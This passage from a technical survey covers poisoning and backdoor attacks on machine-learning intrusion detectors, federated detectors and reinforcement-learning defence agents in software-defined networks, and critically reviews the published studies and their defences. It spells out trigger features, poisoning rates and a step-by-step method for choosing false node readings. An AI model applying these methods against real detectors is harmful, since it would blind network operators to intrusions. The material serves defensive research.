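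An ordinary host can add records to the training data without changing any labels, because the operator's own process labels the traffic that the host sends. Both *BEBP* (2018), an early poisoning method for intrusion detectors, and a 2021 review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, treat periodic retraining as the attacker's opportunity to poison the model. The attacker needs records that the labeller will accept as benign but that still shift the model, and these usually lie near the boundary between benign and malicious traffic.

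A compromised switch could do this without sending any traffic, by reporting 540 packets a second for a harmless host that sends 50. An analyst who investigated would find a clean machine and confirm the benign label.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is harder to notice than label flipping or boundary traffic, which make a detector worse in ways that testing might reveal. The attacker sets some feature to an unusual value, the trigger, in a small number of training records and labels them benign. The model learns to classify traffic with this value as benign but behaves normally on all other traffic. The attacker later adds the trigger to real attacks so that the detector classifies them as benign.

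Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, measured how few records this takes. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow, and poisoned between 0.0005% and 1% of the training data. They also tried to remove the backdoor afterwards by pruning. This means deleting the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, then training the model a little more on clean data. For brute-force attacks (repeated password guessing), the share of attack flows that got through was:

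| Poisoned records per million | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 500 | 100% | 1% |

Spelter and colleagues say that poisoning 0.001% of the data, or 10 records per million, is enough for a highly effective backdoor. In this table it takes 20 to 50 records per million, still a tiny share. The best triggers were timing features, such as the total time between packets. Packet rates worked less well alone, but two packet rates combined succeeded almost every time at the lowest poisoning levels tested. With a two-feature trigger, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

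Pruning worked well except at 50 records per million, where a quarter of the attacks still got through. The researchers connect this to the point where the backdoor first becomes fully reliable. It might equally be chance, since the table gives only one figure per level and doesn't show how much the results varied between runs.

Pruning also requires the defender to know the trigger. To find it, the researchers changed one feature at a time and recorded how large a change made the model classify attacks as benign. This didn't work by itself, because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When they had poisoned the rate of packets from the server, that feature ranked only 21st. So they trained a second model on a small set of trusted data and looked for the features on which the two models differed most. The poisoned feature then came first. When the trigger was a timing feature,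 it came second, just behind an unpoisoned feature.

The experiment changed feature values in a table and sent no traffic. A client can increase the time between its own packets by pausing, but this also makes the flow longer and lowers its packet rate, so a trigger that changes only one of these features describes a flow that can't exist. An attacker could probably produce an equivalent of the successful timing triggers in real traffic. This is less certain for the pair of packet rates, because one of them also includes the packets the server sends back.

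### The 2025 study

In *SoK*, Yasarathna and Le-Khac (2025) give the most direct comparison of attacks on SDN detectors. They trained the same convolutional neural network design separately on three datasets to distinguish benign traffic from floods and botnets. CICIDS2017 comes from a conventional network, InSDN comes from an SDN, and CICIoT2023 covers small connected devices. They used 70% of each dataset for training and ran attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, with default settings.

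Poisoning lowered accuracy from 98.23% to 96.36% on CICIDS2017, from 99.52% to 94.17% on InSDN and from 99.64% to 97.04% on CICIoT2023.

These figures are hard to use because Yasarathna and Le-Khac don't state what share of the training records they poisoned or which kind of poisoning they ran. A loss of 5.35 points on InSDN would be alarming if they had poisoned 0.1% of the records, but reassuring if they had poisoned 30%. The attack was probably a simple corruption of the data, because it ran in less than half a second on every dataset, far too little time to train the network repeatedly in search of the most harmful records. Their description of the attacker doesn't settle which kind it was, because they class poisoning as a black-box attack, with no view of the model, but elsewhere give the attacker knowledge of the training data and the model's architecture.

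Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. On InSDN the final test set had about 51,000 records, so the model made roughly 2,700 extra mistakes. If these were scattered at random, the detector is only slightly worse, but if they were mostly one botnet's flows, it may now miss that botnet entirely. A model that misses every record of a botnet making up 1% of the test set loses only one percentage point of accuracy. The study's other columns don't help, because its recall figures for poisoning equal its accuracy figures to the last digit. Averaging each class's recall (the share of its records that the model finds) in proportion to class size always gives this result, because the average equals the share of all records that the model got right.

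Spelter and colleagues' backdoors are the extreme case. By the measure that Yasarathna and Le-Khac used, they would have looked almost harmless.

### Training with other people's updates

In federated learning, several sites train one detector without sharing their traffic. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends the new parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result. For an SDN operator, the sites might be separate domains, each with its own controller. This protects privacy, but it also lets every site alter the training, which outsiders usually can't do. A site chooses its own records and labels, and it can also send the server fabricated parameters.

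A plain average gives little protection against this. If nine sites send a change of +1 for a parameter and the tenth sends −19, the average is −1, but the median is still 1. In robust aggregation, the server combines updates using a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme updates can't move far. Another such rule, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

With ordinary label flipping, the attacker's site still trains normally on false labels, so the update is less extreme. *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025) found anything from severe damage to almost none, depending on the training settings and the dataset. In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) poisoned one of ten sites. The server could easily detect the flipped labels, but changes to the features did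 damage while accuracy stayed high.

In *FL-NDR*, Pillai and Mathivanan (2026) ran the test closest to an actual SDN. Ten sites trained a flood detector on 93,910 records from an emulated SDN, and from the fifth round one site flipped half its labels. They report that accuracy fell from 98.60% to 93.59%. They tried to repair the model by returning to an earlier checkpoint, with or without excluding the bad site. Accuracy recovered, to 98.81%, only when they returned to the checkpoint from just before that site first took part and excluded the site afterwards. The other three repairs ended near 93.7%. They conclude that rollback and quarantine must be used together.

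Their error counts suggest a different explanation. All six runs use the same dataset, but the test data contain 36,082 attack records in the clean run and the successful repair, and 37,195 in the other four. Flipping half of one site's 9,391 labels at random would produce a net increase of about 1,090 attack labels, very close to the actual difference of 1,113. So the researchers seem to have scored those four runs against the flipped labels.

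About 5% of all the labels would then be wrong, and an undamaged model would score about 93.7% against them, almost exactly what the poisoned model and the three failed repairs scored. This would also explain why retraining from scratch with only the nine honest sites apparently failed, even though the clean run also started from scratch and reached 98.60% in the same number of rounds. If so, the poisoning did hardly any harm and the repairs had almost nothing to fix. The totals also cover all 93,910 records, so there is no sign of a separate test set.

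The method for catching the bad site has a problem as well. It looks for an unusual mix of benign and attack labels, because flipping half the labels at random pushes the mix towards 50/50. An attacker could flip equal numbers in each direction and leave the mix unchanged. And since the traffic never leaves the site, the server may have to rely on the site's own account of its labels. (Pillai and Mathivanan also cite a 48.4% fall in accuracy from Yasarathna and Le-Khac as a reason to defend against poisoning, but that figure comes from membership inference, which doesn't alter the detector at all.)

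### Robust aggregation and its costs

Robust rules work best when honest sites resemble each other. Pillai and Mathivanan gave all ten sites the same mix of traffic, but real domains differ. A university network and a factory network carry different applications and face different attacks. If only one site has encountered a new botnet, its update will be unusual but legitimate, and a rule that discards outliers may discard it. Lavaur and colleagues also found mitigation harder when sites differ.

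*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) measures the effect of poisoning on an anomaly detector that several water utilities train together. Robust aggregation failed to prevent poisoning by any of four attacks that replayed, rearranged or subtly altered sensor data. Krum rejected the malicious updates, but recall for the targeted attacks still fell by 9.2 points because the rule keeps only one site's update and discards what all the other honest sites have learned.

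The same study tested a check on the data before training, using relations that physical measurements have to satisfy. The check rejected every batch of false data but admitted every attacker who trained on honest data and then tampered with the update, so a defender needs to check both the data and the updates. The comparable check in a network is to match packet counts at the two ends of a link. It has the same gap at the network's edge as it does when used to detect misreported loads.

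Privacy protections can also interfere with defences such as the median or Krum, which need the individual updates. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for oilfield networks, tries to combine secure aggregation with this kind of defence and claims to resolve part of the conflict.

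A server can check how well each site's model performs instead of comparing updates with each other. *BRFID* (2026) studied label flipping in federated forests, which are collections of decision trees, on CICIDS2017 with different attacks at different sites. Training on false labels produces a bad local model, so this check should work against crude flipping. It does not expose a backdoored model, which performs well on everything except the trigger.

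Improvements in average measures can also be misleading here. *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence that uses a statistical distribution to identify malicious participants, improved recall for the attacked class by up to 70%, but improved the overall F1 score, which combines recall with precision, by only 1% to 14%. The attack had concentrated its harm in one class, so a defender who watched only the overall score would have missed most of both the harm and the benefit.

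### Filtering, trusted data and rollback

An operator who trains alone has no other sites to compare with, so they have to judge the records directly. In the threshold example, suppose ordinary benign traffic rarely exceeds 300 packets a second, and the operator discards every benign record above that. This removes all 100 false records at 900, but an attacker who knows about the filter can send 100 records at 300 instead. The benign mean then rises to 120 and the threshold to 560, so the filter reduces the shift from 40 to 10. The filter also discards legitimate records from the nightly backup, which runs at 500.

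The 2021 review says that filtering depends on restrictive assumptions, and later results fit this. *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) combined filtering with adversarial training and tested the defence on several kinds of model, though not on SDN detectors. With 20% of the data poisoned, random forests kept a recall of at least 84.19%, and neural networks kept at least 97% against all three attacks tested. But naive Bayes models, which treat features as independent, fell to 57% on one dataset. This contradicts the thesis's summary, which reports recall above 75% for every model. The defence lowered accuracy by about three points on average.

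A small set of trusted records makes most defences easier. The operator can test every new model on it before deployment, and Spelter and colleagues needed one to train their comparison model. Testing on such a set will reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it will miss a backdoor unless the records happen to contain the trigger. The set also gets out of date as traffic changes, and if the operator refreshes it from live traffic, the attacker can poison it too.

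Rollback has a similar weakness. It requires a checkpoint from before the poisoning began, so the operator has to know when that was. Pillai and Mathivanan's attack started at full strength in a known round. With slow drift, each model is only slightly worse than the last, which makes the start hard to identify. An operator who goes back far enough to be safe also loses whatever the detector has since learned about new attacks.

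Yasarathna and Le-Khac rate thirteen defences for coverage, cost and suitability to SDNs. They rate record filtering as moderate in coverage and low in cost. They based the ratings on earlier literature and state that they did not test the defences. Yet they write in their conclusion that ensembles and other methods "struggled against adaptive attacks", which reads as if they had tested them.

### Labels that were wrong to begin with

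The CICIDS2017 dataset contained false labels even without poisoning. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen reported mistakes in how its makers generated traffic, assembled packets into flows, computed features and assigned labels. For example, the program that built the flow records could treat a TCP connection as finished too early and turn the leftover packets into a second flow, which then received its own attack label. The researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

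Yasarathna and Le-Khac don't mention correcting the data. Their clean accuracy of 98.23% therefore measures agreement with the dataset's labels, some of which may be wrong. A model can agree with wrong labels if the errors follow a pattern, as the leftover packets do. The 1.87 points lost to poisoning could easily be smaller than the change from correcting the data. Backdoor results are less affected, because they come from comparing the same flows with and without the trigger. But *BRFID* uses the quality of each site's model as its warning sign, and mislabelled data could make an honest site look suspicious.

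These experiments would be unrealistic even with perfect labels, because the researchers put the false records straight into the training set. An attacker on a real network has to send the traffic and hope that a switch counts it, the feature program summarises it as intended, the operator samples it, and the labeller accepts it. Each step could remove or change some of the poison.

The detector also affects its own training data. Blocking a flow cuts it short, so blocked attacks look shorter and quieter in the next training set than they otherwise would, while attacks that got through appear at full length, possibly labelled benign. If a poisoned detector lets a botnet through and labels its own training records, it will produce many more examples of that botnet mislabelled as benign than the attacker supplied. A fixed dataset can't reproduce this effect because its records don't change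 with the detector's decisions.

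## How can a reinforcement-learning agent that runs the network be poisoned, and can it be protected?

A control agent learns from experiences, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An attacker can falsify the rewards or the states, though there are no labels to flip. A poisoned agent can do more direct damage than a poisoned detector, because it may isolate healthy machines or leave infected ones connected.

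In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues tried both kinds of poisoning on agents that defend an SDN. Later studies reused much of their design.

### A defender for 32 machines

The team emulated a network of 32 nodes and 48 links in Mininet, with OpenDaylight as the controller. An intruder starts with three infected nodes and spreads from neighbour to neighbour towards a critical server. It always follows the same strategy, infecting a node only if that node is closer to the network's backbone, in the backbone, or in the server's subnet.

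The agent's state is a list of 80 ones and zeros, which record whether each node is compromised and whether each link is up. At each step it picks one of 68 actions. It can isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the server, or do nothing. The reward depends on whether the server is safe, how many nodes can still reach it, how many nodes are compromised, and whether the action was valid and used few resources. A separate detection system supplies the list of compromised nodes. Before any poisoning, it finds 90% of them and raises no false alarms.

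Han and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. Double Deep Q-Networks (DDQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network and uses a second network to score the action that the first one rates highest. This corrects an upward bias, since the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) explores with several copies of the agent in parallel. It learns how good each state is and a policy π(*a*|*s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

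Both agents learned to protect the server by isolating four nodes. The DDQN agent preserved 21 of the 32 nodes, meaning they stayed clean and could still reach the server. The A3C agent chose a slightly different set of four and preserved 20.

### Flipping rewards

One attack changes the sign of some rewards, so the agent receives a penalty for a good action or a bonus for a bad one. The attacker may alter at most 5% of all experiences and chooses them using the agent's prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate. Q-learning uses this same error to adjust its estimates.

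The attacker tries to increase the square of this error, which training is meant to reduce. Suppose the reward is 0.5, the discounted value of the next state is 0.2 and the current estimate is 1.0. The error is −0.3 and its square is 0.09. If the attacker flips the reward to −0.5, the error becomes −1.3 and its square 1.69. In each batch of experiences, the attacker finds those where the reward and the error have opposite signs, as in this example, and flips the reward of the one with the largest error.

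The attack raised the DDQN agent's loss, but the agent still learned the best actions. It only took longer, sometimes much longer.

Flipping the sign of a few rewards may do so little because it doesn't change how the actions rank. If an attacker flips a random 5% of rewards, the average reward for every action shrinks to 90% of its true value (0.95 − 0.05), so the actions stay in the same order. The real attack wasn't random, but it aimed to make the agent's predictions wrong rather than to make a bad action look better than a good one.

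An attacker with that second aim might do more damage with the same 5% of experiences. Suppose a good action earns 0.8, a worse one earns 0.6, and the agent takes the good one in 30% of its experiences. Flipping the sign of one in seven of the good action's rewards lowers its average to 0.57, below the worse action's. This changes only 4.3% of all experiences. The toy case ignores later rewards, but it shows that the limit found in 2018 applies to one attack and may not apply to reward poisoning in general.

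The selection rule also misses some harmful flips because it excludes cases where the reward and the error have the same sign. Han and colleagues exclude them on the grounds that flipping the reward would reduce the loss, but this is true only for small changes. With a reward of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, flipping the reward to −0.5 changes the error to −0.9, so the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Such cases should become more common as the agent improves and its errors shrink.

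### Two false readings per step

The more damaging attack leaves the reward formula alone and changes what the agent observes. At every step, the attacker adds one false positive (a clean node reported as compromised) and one false negative (a compromised node reported as clean). A compromised switch or a malicious application could supply such readings. So could traffic that fools the detection system. The attack works like this:

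1. The agent acts, and the network moves to a new state.
2. The attacker looks up which action has the highest Q-value in that state.
3. The attacker goes through the nodes one at a time, reverses each node's status on paper, and notes how far the value of that best action falls.
4. The attacker keeps the false positive and the false negative that lower it most.
5. The agent receives the state with both false readings in it, along with a reward that may also be wrong, since the reward depends partly on how many nodes are compromised.

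In this example, a network has three machines, A, B and C. Only A is infected, and the agent can isolate one machine at a time. The Q-values below are invented.

| Machines reported as compromised | Isolate A | Isolate B | Isolate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the truth) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
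| B and C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The best action is to isolate A, with a value of 0.8. A is the only infected machine, so it is the only possible false negative, and reporting it as clean lowers that value to 0.1. For the false positive, the attacker picks B because reporting it as infected lowers the value to 0.5, while reporting C lowers it only to 0.6. With both false readings, only B appears infected to the agent. The agent therefore isolates B, which is healthy, and A keeps spreading the infection.

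The row for A and C shows a weakness in the attack method. A false report about C lowers the value of isolating A, but isolating A is still the best choice, so the agent acts correctly. The attack succeeds only when another action's value exceeds that of the correct one.

In the 32-node network, this happened often enough to cut the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent. Han and colleagues repeated each set of attack experiments 15 to 25 times.

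Those figures are for a white-box attacker who can falsify the status of any node. The attacker falsifies only two readings at each step, but the chosen nodes change from step to step, so the attacker would need influence over many nodes. The researchers therefore counted which nodes the attack chose most often and restricted it to two possible false positives and two possible false negatives. These limits weakened the attack, especially the one on false negatives, but the agents still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without poisoning.

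The permitted false negatives make this version more plausible than it may sound. They were at nodes 2.7 and 3.6 for the DDQN agent and nodes 2.7 and 1.5 for the A3C agent, all of which the intruder controls from the start. To produce them, the intruder only has to keep infected machines from looking infected, which most intruders already try to do. The false positives are harder to produce because they require an alarm about a clean machine elsewhere.

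The attack also worked without access to the agent. The researchers chose the false readings using surrogate models that had different numbers of hidden layers and, in some cases, were trained with the other algorithm. The results were only slightly worse than with white-box access. However, this attacker still needed to know the whole network and the rewards to train a surrogate. The black-box attacker also had some help, because the shortlist of nodes came from white-box runs.

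In another version, the attacker knew the sequence of actions that the agent would eventually learn and tried to prevent each one. This did more damage than the general attack, particularly to the DDQN agent. Steering the agent towards a particular bad action worked less well, which makes sense because an attacker who only wants to prevent an action succeeds if the agent takes any of the 67 others.

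Finally, the researchers limited the poisoning to the first three steps of each training episode. In every case they tried, the attack was weaker but still worked. This limit may restrict the attacker less than it seems, because the agents' own solutions consisted of only four isolations.

### Learned mistakes and momentary ones

A false reading can make even a perfectly trained agent choose badly at that moment. If the agent is still training, it also learns from the false reading, so it may keep choosing badly after the readings are correct again. Researchers outside networking had shown both effects by 2017. Huang and colleagues fooled trained agents with altered inputs, and Behzadan and Munir used altered inputs to keep an agent from learning the right policy.

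The agent in the 2018 experiment keeps learning while it defends the network, so each false reading can both mislead its current decision and teach it a bad policy. Han and colleagues present the results as poisoning, but they don't describe testing a poisoned agent on only true readings. It's therefore unclear how much of the fall from 21 nodes to 3.3 would remain after the false readings stopped. If most of the damage is momentary, the operator can recover by finding and cleaning the compromised switch. If the agent has learned a bad policy, the operator also has to retrain it or restore an earlier version.

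Two extra tests would separate the effects. One would give true readings to a poisoned agent that had stopped learning, and the other would give false readings to an agent trained on clean data.

Stored experiences also make recovery harder. A DDQN agent keeps old experiences in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Han and colleagues' agent used prioritised replay, which selects experiences with large prediction errors more often. False readings are likely to cause large errors, so the agent may train on poisoned experiences more often than on unpoisoned ones. Han and colleagues left the effect of prioritised replay to future work.

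### A larger network and a partial view

The attacker in the 2018 work knew every node and link, which is unrealistic for someone who has just broken in. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) removed that assumption in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*. They emulated a network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender still saw all of it, but the attacker saw either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80 links, and could spread only along links it knew about.

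They also published the reward formula. The agent receives −1 if the server falls or the action is invalid. Otherwise, at step *t*:

*r* = 1 − *α* (*U*/*N*) *β*ᵗ − *C* *k* *β*ᵗ − *m*

*N* is the total number of nodes, *U* is the number that can't reach the server, *C* is the number newly compromised, *k* is the penalty for each newly compromised node, and *m* is the penalty for moving the server, if the agent moved it. The constants *α* and *β* are at least 1, and a *β* above 1 increases the penalty for delay. With both set to 1, eight unreachable nodes and no newly compromised ones give a reward of 0.92.

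Without poisoning, the best policy preserved 92 nodes when the intruder knew the smaller part of the network and 82 when the intruder knew the larger part.

The attacker trained a DDQN surrogate on the visible part of the network and used it against both DDQN and A3C defenders. Han and colleagues again limited which nodes' readings the attacker could falsify, this time to four, six or eight clean nodes and two compromised ones. At each step, the attacker falsified the readings of one or two nodes of each kind. Han and colleagues first ran the attack without that limit, then permitted the nodes it had picked most often, so a real attacker would need a similar trial run, or luck, to control the right machines.

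The attack worked against both algorithms. It was generally stronger when the attacker saw more of the network, because the surrogate then resembled the real agent more closely, and it was stronger when the attacker had more nodes to choose from. With six possible false positives, one false reading of each kind per step did more damage than two. The researchers attribute this to the number of steps affected, since an attacker who uses fewer candidates per step can probably poison more steps. The strongest version, with eight possible false positives, two false readings of each kind per step and a view of 51 nodes, led to the loss of the critical server in almost every run.

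The attack needs few false readings, even though the agents tolerate plenty of ordinary error. Han and colleagues report that the detection rate made no obvious difference to the final results as long as it was at least 75%, so an agent can cope when the detection system misses a quarter of infections at random. The attacker's errors are much more harmful because they concern the nodes that matter most for the next decision, and they recur whenever that decision comes up. In preliminary work, Han and colleagues also found random false readings less effective than chosen ones. Pattanaik and colleagues had found that even random noise was effective against reinforcement learning, but outside network defence.

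Neither experiment exploits a flaw in OpenFlow or in a particular controller. Han and colleagues stress that they used an SDN only as a convenient platform. The same attack should work against any agent that relies on a central list of compromised machines, though an SDN makes such an agent easier to build and gives it more power.

### When both sides learn

A defender's task is easier to learn when the intruder's behaviour is fixed. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks* (Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen, 2023) makes the intruder a learning agent too. The network again had 32 hosts and 48 visible links, but it used the Ryu controller. The attacker tried to capture a critical server, and the defender tried to isolate it or hold out until the game ended. In one pairing, a DDQN agent attacked and a NEC2DQN agent defended, and then they swapped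 roles. NEC2DQN learns quickly at first by reusing strategies from a memory of past successes, then gradually switches to a neural network.

The attacker had full access to the defender's model and experiences, and poisoned the observed states using the method Han and colleagues had introduced. The researchers left out reward flipping, saying that Han and colleagues had found little or no effect. That overstates the 2018 result, which included delays that could be significant.

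They played ten games for each combination. The table shows how many the defender won.

| Defender | Turns allowed | Wins without poisoning | Wins with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC2DQN | 50,000 | 6 | 6 |
| NEC2DQN | 500,000 | 3 | 3 |
| DDQN | 50,000 | 3 | 1 |
| DDQN | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is more vulnerable and NEC2DQN more resilient, but their samples are small. In the pooled results, the DDQN defender's wins fell from 8 in 20 to 2 in 20, and a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two defenders also faced different opponents, so some of the difference between them may be because NEC2DQN is a better attacker.

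The average game lengths are even less informative. In the longest games, the NEC2DQN defender took an average of 15,593 turns to win with poisoning, up from 9,534 without it. Each average covers three wins, and a single game of 39,033 turns accounts for the whole increase.

The table omits the games with a 5,000-turn limit because their results probably contain a mistake. The poisoned games in the two pairings have the same ten lengths in the same order, including 40, 1,138, 99, 4,537 and 4,281 turns, but different winners. Two separate sets of games would almost never match like that.

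The published attack procedure also has an error. It puts clean nodes in the list of false negatives and then sets every node in that list to clean, and it does the reverse with compromised nodes, so following it literally would change nothing. The error may well be in the write-up and not in the code, but the results alone are too noisy to confirm that the attack ran as intended.

### Raising good rewards

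Han and colleagues tried a simple defence in 2018. Whenever the agent receives a positive reward for an action it chose deliberately, rather than at random to explore, the defender raises the reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. The reasoning is that the agent's preferred action is probably still the right one when poisoning begins, so a small bonus should help the agent keep choosing it.

In the one case they tested, the DDQN agent became much less vulnerable to the white-box attack with restricted nodes. Without an attack, the extra 5% could delay the agent in learning the best actions but didn't stop it from learning them. They called the results preliminary and left the case of an attacker who knows about the defence to future work.

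The bonus favours whatever the agent already prefers. That helps an agent that had learned a good policy before the poisoning began, but it could entrench a bad policy in one that has been learning from false readings since the start.

In 2019, Han and colleagues reported that the method also didn't work well in the larger network, but gave no figures or explanation. The cap may be part of the reason. If the agent has isolated three of 100 nodes and nothing else has gone wrong, the 2019 formula gives a reward of about 0.97 (with *α* and *β* at 1), which leaves room for a bonus of only 3%. In the smaller network, each isolated node lowers the reward more, so the reward would be further from the cap. But even a 5% increase is small compared with how much the attack can change a Q-value. In the three-machine example, a false report about B lowers the value of the right action from 0.8 to 0.5,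 and raising 0.5 by 5% gives 0.525, still below the 0.6 for isolating B.

### Undoing the false readings

For the larger network, the researchers proposed the inversion defence, which tries to reverse the attack. The attacker searches for the changes that most lower the value of the best action, so the defender searches for those that most raise it. If the attacker falsely reported A as clean and B as compromised, the defender should find that switching both back gives the highest value, and the agent can then learn from the corrected state. The defender can also keep the tampered experience or discard it.

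The defender doesn't know which nodes' readings the attacker can falsify, so the search has to cover all the nodes. The defender also has to guess how many readings are false at each step.

Han and colleagues tested the defence against the strongest attack, which used two false readings of each kind per step, while the defender assumed one, two or three of each. The intruder captured the server in less than 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%, so the defence helped even when the defender assumed the wrong number. When the defender assumed an attack but there was none, the agent still learned the best actions in most cases. When the DDQN agent fell short of the best result, it preserved only one node fewer.

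However, to search for changes that raise the value of the best action, the defender has to know which action is best in the true state, which the attacker has hidden. The published algorithm instead uses the best action in the tampered state. This works if the attack has lowered the right action's value but left it ranked highest, but the search may go wrong if the attack has already changed the agent's choice.

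The three-machine example shows how. The truth is that A is infected, but the agent sees only B as infected, and its best action is now to isolate B. The defender therefore looks for changes that raise the value of isolating B:

- For a possible false positive, the only candidate is B, so the defender marks B as clean.
- For a possible false negative, the defender compares A with C. Marking A as compromised gives a value of 0.6 for isolating B, while marking C gives 0.7, so the defender chooses C.

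The "corrected" state, which shows C as the only infected machine, is also false, and A has still not been isolated. If the defender had somehow known that isolating A was the right action, the same search would have compared 0.5 for A with 0.1 for C, chosen A, and recovered the true state.

This failure follows from invented values, so the example can't show how common it is. The experimental results suggest that the defence often works, perhaps because the agent often still chooses the right action under attack, or because a value network trained on many states makes realistic corrections more likely than strange ones. Han and colleagues don't report how often the corrected states matched the true ones, which would be the most direct test.

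The defence also uses the agent's own Q-values to evaluate corrections. These are close to random early in training and may be corrupted by poisoning later. Q-values saved before the attack would be safer to use, if the operator had them and the network hadn't changed much since.

The published algorithm also has no rule for leaving a state unchanged. It always makes the number of changes the defender assumed, even when every reading is true. Its good results without an attack are therefore somewhat surprising, though keeping the original experiences alongside the altered ones might explain them.

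For every experience, the defender has to try a change to each of the 100 nodes, whereas the attacker only has to check up to ten permitted nodes. Han and colleagues say the defender's search slows training significantly, but they don't give a figure. They suggest limiting the search to the most important nodes, but an attacker who learned which nodes the defender had excluded could use those.

Their tests didn't include an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could choose false readings that make a wrong action look clearly best, because the defence would then reinforce that action. The attacker could also run the inversion search on a surrogate model and pick readings that the search fails to reverse. Adaptive attacks are likely to be a problem, since Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting altered inputs to neural networks, in work that Han and colleagues reviewed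 in their 2018 paper.

### Rules that override a trained controller

Both of these defences act on training, but another approach corrects a finished agent's worst decisions at run time. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) do this with ReGuard, a system they describe in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. They tested it outside SDN, on agents that control the sending rate of internet connections, choose video quality or spread jobs over servers. These agents' flaws came from ordinary training, not poisoning.

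ReGuard first searches for network conditions in which the agent does much worse than it should. Low performance alone isn't enough, since every method does badly when a link fails. Instead, the search maximises regret, the gap between the agent and the best alternative under the same conditions *e*:

regret(*e*) = *J*(best alternative; *e*) − *J*(agent; *e*)

*J* is the total reward over the whole run. For the alternatives, the researchers mostly use established hand-written methods that work well in different circumstances. They then compare the agent's decisions with those of the method that did best and turn the differences into short rules. A rule might make a congestion controller slow down when the delay and the loss rate are both unusually high. If no rule applies, the agent's decision stands.

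In one scenario, a few large jobs arrived, followed by many small ones. The load balancer, called Park, sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. A simple method that picks the server expected to finish soonest sent 81.1% of the small jobs to the fast servers. ReGuard's rules detect this situation and make the fast servers available again.

One round of rules closed between 79% and 85% of the performance gaps across the three agents and slightly improved their results under normal conditions, whereas retraining the agents on difficult cases tended to make normal performance worse. After three rounds, the average gap in the scenarios that the search found for Park was 2.4%, down from a starting gap reported as 43.5% in one place and 33.5% in another. The rules are also fast enough that the congestion controller needed at most 50.1% of its 10-millisecond decision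 interval with them, compared with 41.4% without.

The same idea could limit the damage from a poisoned control agent in an SDN. An operator could search for situations in which the agent isolates far more machines than a simple method would, and add rules that block those decisions. The search might find a broad flaw like Park's, but it is less likely to find a hidden trigger that affects the agent only in one rare state, because the search would have to come across that state.

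Run-time rules also depend on accurate readings. Hè and colleagues compare reported loads with thresholds, so if a compromised switch under-reports its load, a rule meant to help could send it more traffic. In the three-machine example, a rule against isolating clean machines wouldn't have protected B, because B was reported as infected. Such rules need a second source of evidence, such as a check on the machine itself, or a limit that doesn't depend on the readings, such as a maximum number of isolations per minute.

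### What the scores leave out

The experiments on control agents share some weaknesses with the wider field. *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 for 11 common flaws. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. In 71.2% of the papers, the researchers didn't fully show that training had settled on a stable policy. In 66.7%, they didn't adequately examine how much results varied between training runs, and in 60.6% they at least partly failed to account for information that the agent would lack in practice.

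The 2018 paper by Han and colleagues is one of the 66, but the reviewers don't publish their verdicts on individual papers. They ask for at least five training runs and prefer 20 or more. The paper does well on at least this criterion, because Han and colleagues repeated their attack experiments 15 to 25 times. The work would be harder to reproduce, because neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper gives learning rates or neural network sizes, and the 2019 paper doesn't give values for the constants in its reward formula.

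The reviewers also recommend comparing a trained agent with simpler methods and with random actions. Han and colleagues make no such comparison, so it's hard to say whether a poisoned agent that preserves 3.3 nodes is worse than no agent. A useful baseline would be a rule that isolates whichever reported node is closest to the server. False readings would fool this rule too, but they couldn't change the rule itself, because it doesn't learn from data.

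A fixed opponent is perhaps the most serious limitation. McFadden and colleagues demonstrated this outside SDN, in a simulated company network of 13 hosts. They trained a defender against an intruder who heads straight for the critical server. It scored −19.0 against that intruder, where 0 is the best possible score, but −104.1 against one who tries to take over the whole network on the way. Training against a mixture of the two improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. The order of moves also mattered. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the intruder moved first.

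These losses involved no poisoning. In both of Han and colleagues' experiments, the intruder follows one fixed rule during and after training, so their agents may have a similar weakness. If they do, an attacker could defeat them just by taking a different route through the network, without access to the rewards, readings or training process.

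## What can an attacker learn about the network by probing it?

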